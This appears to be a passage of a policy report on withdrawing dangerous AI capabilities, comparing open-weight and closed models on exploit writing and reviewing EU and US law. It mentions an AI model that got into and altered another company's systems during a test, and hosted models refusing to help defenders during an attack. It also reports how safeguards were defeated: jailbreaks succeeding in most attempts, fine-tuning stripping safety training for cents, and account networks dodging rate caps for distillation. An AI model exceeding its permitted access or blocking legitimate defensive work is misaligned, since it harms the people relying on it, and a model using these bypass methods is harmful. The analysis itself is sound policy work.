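In April, the closest hosted alternative was probably OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts the jumps in cyber capabilities with GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest it has seen since it began testing in 2023. The group would have had to get past OpenAI's safeguards to use GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities. No open-weight model seems to have been comparable.

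In August, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) released GLM-5.3, and later published its weights. Anthropic tested the model on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 past vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. On a harder internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while two other open-weight models solved none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

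GLM-5.3 has safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks, depending on the technique. So if Anthropic had withdrawn Mythos Preview in October instead of April, the group using it could have downloaded GLM-5.3 as a replacement, though it would have needed powerful hardware to run the full model. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash is cheaper, and in one of Anthropic's tests it combined two known flaws into an exploit for $20.40.

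Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that a free competitor is dangerous. But Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also found that GLM-5.3 was similar to Mythos at building exploits, and the research organisation Epoch AI later got working exploits from GLM-5.3 in its own experiments.

Withdrawing Mythos Preview could therefore have removed much less risk in October than in April, although the model hadn't changed. Anthropic made the same kind of argument in the Fable 5 dispute when it pointed out that the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce Amazon's results.

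### How far open models trail closed ones

Several organisations have tried to measure how long open-weight models take to catch up. They usually take an open model released on date *D* with a score of *S*, then find the earliest date *T* on which any closed model had scored at least *S*:

$$\text{gap} = D - T$$

Epoch AI makes this kind of comparison with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate, listed in *Open-weight models*, was around three months.

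In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two tests to compare two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. It covered only cyber capabilities. The first test had 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for people with over ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It had 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

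AISI estimates the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It considers the short tasks better evidence than the simulated networks, because it has fewer networks and can't always tell why a model got stuck in one. The networks also had no active defenders, so the results don't show how either kind of model would do against a well-protected company. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its setup for them.

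*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) gives the newest cyber estimate. The table lists it with the other estimates. The last row is a rough calculation from release dates.

| Test | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, since January 2026 | The best at each date | 4 months on average |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
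| AISI's short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench, compared with Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |

GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with a model from April on ExploitBench, but on Epoch AI's broader cyber index it seems to be at the level closed models reached early in the year. A model can catch up in one skill well before it catches up in others, so a provider that withdraws exploit writing needs an estimate of how close other models are in that skill specifically.

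*How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that the public ones may understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's four-month estimate, the real gap would be nearly eight months. The post also notes that tests can overstate the gap, because researchers often run open models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host makes a model look worse than it is.

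All of these gaps measure how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have just reached, not how long open models will need to match today's best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal project, gives an example from June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. GLM-5.3 repeated that jump on one benchmark within a few months.

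### How much time a withdrawal buys

Suppose a hosted model is the first with some harmful capability, an equally good open model will appear *G* days after its release, and the provider withdraws the capability on day *D*. The withdrawal then keeps the capability out of reach for

$$\max(0,\; G - D)$$

days. With a gap of 120 days and a fix on day 13, as in the earlier worked example, this is 107 days. If the fix is ready only on day 63, it is 57 days. With a gap of 210 days, the figures are 197 and 147. A provider that takes five months to notice the capability gains nothing in the first case and about two months in the second.

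If a rival provider's hosted model already has the capability, attackers can switch to it immediately, so disabling the capability helps only to the extent that the rival's safeguards stop them.

However, not everyone will switch to another tool. Open-weight image generators could produce sexualised pictures of real people years before Grok added its editing button, and Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that they added considerable risk. Yet Grok's users made huge numbers of such images, probably because the button took no skill. Disabling the button would have prevented a lot of harm even though the capability remained available elsewhere.

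People who want exploits for a real attack are more likely to switch to another model. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant says hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. These discussions are evidence of interest, not of successful attacks, but we would expect to see them if attackers were looking for a replacement for hosted models.

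Withdrawing a capability can make misuse harder to see. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that people who lose access to a supervised service move to unsupervised ones. His evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that their employees used forbidden AI tools. Neither example involves a provider withdrawing a model, but the argument seems right for a capability that is already common, because a provider that bans an attacker can no longer see the attacker's requests. Gomes expects fewer people to move to unsupervised services if they have a monitored alternative.

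### Copying by distillation

Other developers can catch up through their own research or by copying existing models. One way to copy is distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). Anthropic has accused Chinese firms of doing this.

Those firms allegedly used large networks of accounts, which make it easy to get around a cap on requests per account. A network of 20,000 accounts, each limited to 50 answers a day, could collect 10 million answers in ten days. A cap is therefore of little use unless the provider can recognise that the accounts belong together.

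The provider can also control what the answers contain. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, may be an example. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that CAISI scored it at 32% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. These scores measure progress through the stages of an exploit, so they can't be compared with the complete exploits above. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse.

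When hosted models refuse to write exploits, a developer who trains a copy on their outputs may get few examples of the skill. A classifier meant to stop attackers may therefore also keep the skill out of copies. The classifier can't keep out general programming and reasoning, though, and a copy that learns these well may develop a good deal of exploit-writing ability without such examples.

Gomes lists further countermeasures. Protected hardware stops people from stealing a model's weights, but distillation requires only the model's answers. A watermark in those answers may later show where a student model's training data came from. The provider could then sue the student model's developer for copyright infringement or breach of contract, if a court has jurisdiction over the developer, but the student model would keep its capabilities.

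Withdrawing a model early also stops others from distilling it, which could lengthen the gap. But the evidence from Mythos Preview isn't encouraging. Anthropic never released it to the public, so outsiders had few opportunities to distil it, yet GLM-5.3 came close to it on ExploitBench about four months later. Z.ai may have learned from other hosted models or developed the capability itself.

### What defenders did with the interval

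A delay of a few months is useful if someone uses the time to make the capability less dangerous. Project Glasswing was meant to do this by giving Mythos Preview to trusted defenders so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

Fasano and colleagues say the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, which is Anthropic's count of flaws found, whether or not they were repaired. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, provides better evidence because it had to check each report and write the fix. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla says it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after getting access to the model, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. That is roughly 14 times its earlier monthly rate, though the totals don't show how many of the bugs attackers could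 have used.

Less capable models had already been useful for this work. Anthropic describes an earlier two-week collaboration in which Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity and sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Mythos Preview probably doesn't account for all of the jump in April, since Mozilla had by then learned how to handle such reports. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports a spike in disclosures of software flaws after Mythos, a sign that its effect may extend beyond Firefox.

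A security fix protects people only once they install it, and publishing it can help attackers in the meantime. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines this "patch gap", the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines. Turning a patch into an exploit used to require rare expertise in taking software apart. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it ships them, and GLM-5.3 used these changes to build working exploits for six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. Anthropic got similar results with Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches.

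Even if a fix is published before an equally capable open model appears, many organisations may not have installed it by then. Suppose a defender finds a flaw and publishes a fix 60 days after the hosted model appears, and organisations install it at about the pace in Verizon's study, where 16% did nothing and the median time to a full fix was 43 days. If the open model arrives after 120 days, about 48% of organisations will still be vulnerable. If it arrives after 210 days, about 23% will be. The developer jyn similarly argues in *A year to fix security* that AI now makes flaws fast to find and fix, and that the remaining difficulty is deploying the fixes.

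Defenders also need to keep their access while everyone else loses it. Glasswing's partners could use the interval because Glasswing was an allowlist. The June suspension took Mythos 5 away from them too, for at least two weeks. A shutdown that includes defenders leaves them less time to use the model before the capability is available elsewhere.

Open models can help defenders too, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during the attack by OpenAI's agents. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports the view of Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The patching figures support Papadatos for organisations that install fixes slowly. A company like Mozilla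 is in a much better position because it can repair its own product and send the fix to its users.

### Withdrawing a capability together

Suppose four providers each host a model that can write equally good exploits. If one provider withdraws the capability, attackers can still use the other three models, and the amount of misuse may hardly change. Most of the benefit comes when the fourth provider acts. The first provider to act loses customers and achieves little, so each has a reason to wait for the others. If all four agreed to act on the same day, none would lose customers to the rest, and attackers would have to fall back on an older or open model.

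Providers have begun to build some of what such an agreement would need. The severity scales for jailbreaks give them a common way to describe a problem. After the June suspension, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. It also wants binding rules that apply equally to all developers of frontier models, which would remove the advantage of waiting. But none of this commits anyone to withdraw a capability when a competitor does.

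The providers would first have to agree that the capability is dangerous. In June, Anthropic and the government couldn't agree on this for one model. Four competitors would each have their own tests, and each would have revenue to protect. Competition law could also be an obstacle, because it generally restricts agreements between rivals to withhold products. A government order or exemption could solve this, at least within one country.

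Open-weight models are harder to include. The Next Web says the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk reportedly doesn't cover them so far. Developers can't recall weights once they are released, so they would have to coordinate beforehand. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for this reason. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company first spent two weeks evaluating the model's safety with vetted security partners. OpenAI's and Anthropic's allowlists, by contrast, have no end date.

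Two weeks may be enough to find some serious flaws, but the median time to install a fix in Verizon's study was about three times as long. A delay of several months would help defenders much more. But Z.ai would have little reason to delay alone, since another open-weight developer could publish a similar model first.

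## Who decides on withdrawal, and the case against central control

Z.ai chose to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, while Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because of a government order. Most people would probably want someone to have the power to withdraw a model that helps attackers. But anyone with that power can also withdraw a harmless one, and much of the opposition to central control comes from this worry.

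### Providers, hosts and governments

A provider can withdraw its own hosted model at any time, subject to its contracts. Signatories to the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) may offer a model only if its large-scale risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary", add safeguards and assess the risks again before they proceed. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Each company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, though it has to justify them and include a safety margin. The company that would lose money from a withdrawal therefore makes the first decision.

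A cloud company that hosts a model can also stop serving it, whatever the developer wants, though this might breach a contract.

Governments usually can't disable an AI capability themselves, so they order a company to do it and punish the company if it refuses. The US government could have punished Anthropic in June, for example, if Anthropic had ignored the export-control directive.

### The European Commission's powers

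Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, ask the provider of a general-purpose model to meet its legal obligations, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also ask for new safeguards if an official evaluation has raised serious concern about a "systemic risk", roughly a danger from the most capable models that could spread widely. Every request must be "necessary and appropriate", but the article sets no further condition on asking a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the Commission doesn't seem to need an evaluation first.

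Under Article 101, the Commission can enforce these requests with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion.

The Commission has had these powers since August 2, 2026. The Next Web reports that they apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic after recent cyber incidents. For models on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, according to EUbusiness.

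A withdrawal under Article 93 would probably be slow. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks with providers. It may also open a formal dialogue before making a request. If the provider then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Christoph says the AI Office, which does this work, has too few staff for its duties, and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

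*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Commission a faster route in emergencies. When there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health, the Commission can order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market. It needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. But it still needs that apparent violation, so if a provider had done everything the Act requires and someone then discovered a new harmful capability, the Commission might have to wait until the provider failed to deal with it.

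### Recalling weights that people have downloaded

The Act's exceptions for open-source models don't cover those that present a systemic risk (Recital 104). The Commission could therefore ask the developer of a powerful open-weight model to recall it, but it's unclear what the developer would have to do.

Article 3 defines recall and withdrawal for AI systems, the finished products that people use, but not for the models inside them. Recalling a system means trying to get it returned, taken out of service or disabled after customers have it. Withdrawing one means trying to stop further supply. The table applies these definitions to models by analogy.

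| Request | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | The provider limits access, for instance to approved users | The developer changes the licence or screens new downloaders |
| Withdraw | The provider stops offering the model | The developer deletes its download page and asks repositories to do the same |
| Recall | The provider cuts off existing customers | The developer asks holders to delete their copies and hosts to stop serving the model |

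Both definitions refer to measures "aiming" at a result, so a developer could argue that it had recalled its model by publishing a request to delete it, even if nobody complied. The definition of recall also covers only systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A recall might therefore not cover a hobbyist's copy at home.

The Commission may also have trouble reaching people who modify a model. Gomes points out that, under the Commission's guidelines, someone who changes a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. Removing a model's safeguards takes so little computing power that it falls below that threshold. The Commission may therefore be unable to send an Article 93 request to the person who uploads the most dangerous version.

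An EU order also applies only to the EU market. A provider could comply by blocking European users while still serving everyone else, including attackers elsewhere who target Europe.

### American law after SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. When ordering a shutdown, the developer would have had to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power would also have needed the ability to shut down their customers' computing resources. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether people used them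 in high-risk settings.

Developers of open models had objected that they couldn't shut down copies on other people's machines. The legislature accepted this, and its final text limited a full shutdown to training and to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. The duty would therefore have been useful for making providers prepare and test a procedure, but it wouldn't have disabled downloaded copies. A developer could even have narrowed its shutdown duty by publishing the weights, although other parts of the bill required safeguards before release.

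The state laws that followed emphasise disclosure. According to Zhang and colleagues, California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents (within 72 hours in New York). Zhang and colleagues mention no general duty in either law to shut down or recall a dangerous model. However, a developer that promises in its framework to withdraw a model under certain conditions could break the law if it doesn't.

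Zhang and colleagues found no comprehensive federal AI regulation. The US government does have a voluntary safety review for advanced models, but MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls it voluntary in name only, because a company that doesn't cooperate risks export controls or some other intervention. The government can therefore get a hosted model withdrawn, as it did in June, but it used an export law rather than one that defines when a model is too dangerous to stay online.

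### Withdrawals for bad reasons

If a provider can cut off every user within hours, a mistaken or political order can take effect just as fast. After the June suspension, the consultancy Forrester warned in *Total Recall* that who can switch a model off, and with how little notice, is a new risk unrelated to the model's capabilities.

Critics can't easily judge whether the order was justified, because the government published no evidence. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court over military use of Claude. This doesn't show that the order was retaliation, but customers can't rule it out when officials keep their reasons secret. A future government could use the same power against a model whose answers it disliked.

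Supporters of central control can reply that better rules would solve the problem. VERIK (2026), a little-known commentary site, suggests separate procedures for different findings, such as a jailbreak that reveals only widely available capabilities and one that crosses a threshold of catastrophic risk. It also recommends standards of evidence, an appeal and a published rationale. The severity scales that Anthropic and CNAS proposed could provide some of the criteria, and independent testers could provide evidence. The EU's code requires signatories to give a number of these testers free access to a model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one already judged safe. Testers with such access might have settled much of the June dispute.

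The EU also offers some protection against unfair penalties. Before the Commission fines a provider, it must present its preliminary findings. The provider can then see the documents behind those findings and has at least 21 days to reply. According to Recital 169, the EU's Court of Justice can review all decisions the Commission makes under the Act.

But a fair hearing takes time. If a provider had 21 days to reply before a withdrawal, the hosted model in the earlier worked example would have 34.7 days of full use instead of 13.9. For a dangerous capability, a government will want to act first and hear the appeal later, as the EU's interim measures allow. A wrongly withdrawn model would then stay offline during the appeal. To limit the damage from a mistake, emergency orders could expire after a week unless the government publishes its evidence, though some evidence may be too dangerous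 to publish.

Better rules for governments also don't protect customers from a provider's bad decisions. A provider may withdraw a model because it costs too much to run and call this a safety measure. Customers have only the rights in their contracts, and few are large enough to negotiate much.

### Dependence on foreign companies

People outside the United States have a further reason to worry about June's order. It applied only to foreign nationals, so if there had been a working nationality check, Americans could have kept Fable 5 while everyone else lost it.

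Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that most countries have little choice but to depend on foreign providers. He cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the specialised chips that AI needs. China and the United States had 49 cloud regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. The United States had about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A country without such machines can't train a leading model, but it can download one with open weights and adapt it to its own languages and institutions. Restricting open weights would therefore deepen its dependence on foreign clouds.

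This gap might close as AI gets cheaper. Gomes cites an estimate that the price of running a GPT-3.5-level model fell more than 280-fold in two years. But he argues that training remains expensive, and that a country using a cheap foreign API still sends its data abroad and can still lose the service.

A hospital in Brazil could reduce the risk of disruption by signing contracts with two providers and requiring each to give several months' warning of an ordinary retirement. Neither measure would help much if both providers were American and the same order covered both. A provider that has just discovered a dangerous capability also cannot give months of notice. The most dependable fallback is probably a model downloaded to local machines, although the hospital would have to maintain it.

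Gomes wants any open weights to come with safeguards in the hardware, such as chips that prove what software they are running and limit large jobs without that proof. An international body, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would oversee the system. This might let countries run models without a foreign company's permission, but Gomes acknowledges that existing chips would remain a problem. The proposal could also create another central point of control, since whoever decides which software the chips accept could block a model everywhere.

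### Concentrated power and shared failures

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that restrictions on open weights might mainly concentrate power in the largest AI companies, since only they could afford to meet the rules. More than 230 companies and organisations have signed a letter defending open weights. Critics accused Anthropic of supporting a ban, which Amodei denied. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory testing for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

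Buytaert would give each party duties that match what it controls. Developers would be responsible for training, testing and release, and repositories for a file's origin and integrity. Companies that build products would be responsible for permissions and tools, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this with road safety, where the law sets standards for cars, licenses drivers and can hold a bar liable for serving someone who is already drunk.

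Control after release works well when someone between the model and the harm wants to prevent it. For example, a company can require human approval before its coding agent deletes a database. But a criminal group that has downloaded a model controls every step after release. Only the developer could have stopped it, by not publishing the weights. Buytaert accepts that release could be the last chance to control a model that makes catastrophic harm much easier, and would allow governments to block such a release.

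Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, rejects the claim that open models disrupt the dominance of a few companies. He would hold them to the same standards as closed models, with a narrow exemption for genuine non-commercial research. The exemption would protect some academics, but not a small company with a commercial product. A publicly funded independent testing body could reduce the cost of meeting the standards for such companies. The largest developers would still own the most capable hosted models and choose whom to serve, within government rules.

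A gateway can also be more reliable on average than separate copies of a model but worse in an emergency, because when it fails, all its users lose access at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 hospitals each run their own copy, and each copy is down 1% of the time. On average, two hospitals are without the model at any moment, and the others can help them. If all 200 use one gateway that is down only 0.1% of the time, the average falls to 0.2 hospitals. But for almost nine hours a year, every hospital is without the model, and none can help the others.

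A badly designed safeguard can cause the same kind of shared failure, as when hosted models refused to help Hugging Face during the July attack. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* notes that advocates of open weights repeated the refusal story all week.

Providers can reduce this risk by using several hosts or by keeping essential customers connected during a shutdown. However, extra hosts can slow a withdrawal, and attackers might take over an exempt customer's account.

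### Keeping the most capable models hosted

The main argument for hosting is that a provider can correct a mistake. Toh and Jain propose a system that keeps this option for the most capable models and leaves weaker ones open. Their first tier, for learning, consists of deliberately limited models that anyone may download and use anonymously. The second, for exploration, covers stronger models for research and business, whose users may have to register and meet stricter conditions for more capable models. The third covers frontier models, which only approved organisations could use, and nobody could download the weights.

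A model's capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and safety record each suggest a tier. The model goes into the highest one:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{capability}},\; T_{\text{autonomy}},\; T_{\text{domain}},\; T_{\text{usage}})$$

For example, a tutoring program belongs in the first tier based on its purpose, but it goes into the third if it runs on a model with frontier capabilities.

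This rule is cautious because one high score is enough to restrict a model, even if the others are low. It will also restrict some models by mistake. If each of the four assessments had an independent 5% chance of wrongly placing a second-tier model in the third tier, at least one would do so 18.5% of the time.

Toh and Jain recommend that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, certify the tiers rather than developers, and that an international organisation publish common criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. This reasonably addresses the worry that AI companies would write rules for their own benefit. It does less for countries without frontier models, because the proposal controls who may use a model more carefully than who may switch it off. An institute in Brazil could approve a hospital for the third tier, but an American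 provider could still refuse to serve it, or the US government could forbid the provider to do so.

Gomes also questions whether hosting keeps safeguards in place. He cites an experiment that weakened a hosted model's safety training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. Toh and Jain reply that the provider can detect such an attack and revoke access, which seems right if the provider monitors fine-tuning. The experiment supports screening fine-tuning much more strongly than it supports publishing the weights.

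### The same review for open models

MacCarthy agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea. He wants the US government to review them under the same rules as closed ones and ban only those that fail. He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test and altered them. Meta planned to publish the weights of a newer version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should excuse Meta from testing it as thoroughly as a closed model.

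He would enforce a ban through repositories such as Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, which US law can reach. He expects this to drive banned models underground, where ordinary companies won't look for them. That is plausible, but determined attackers could still pass the weights to one another directly, as people did with LLaMA.

Supporters of tiers and supporters of openness disagree most about who has to prove what. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Toh and Jain would provisionally move a model up a tier if its developer hasn't shown that it is safe. Buytaert thinks the government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm (mass casualties or something comparable) much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully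 reduce the danger. In July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met this standard, though he thought it only a matter of time. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the following month, but even a model that can write browser exploits may not meet it.

The choice matters most when the evidence is poor, which is common for new models. There is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer in these cases, because a harmless model that stays hosted for too long can still be published later, while nobody can take back a dangerous model once it is published. The delay still harms researchers, small companies and countries that need a local copy.

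Waiting also achieves less if another developer soon publishes an equally capable model. MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China, where many of the leading open-weight models come from. He would make compliance with US safety rules a condition of access to the American market, to give Chinese companies a reason to accept them. That might persuade a company that sells services to Americans, but it would have less effect on one that mainly wants to give its weights away.
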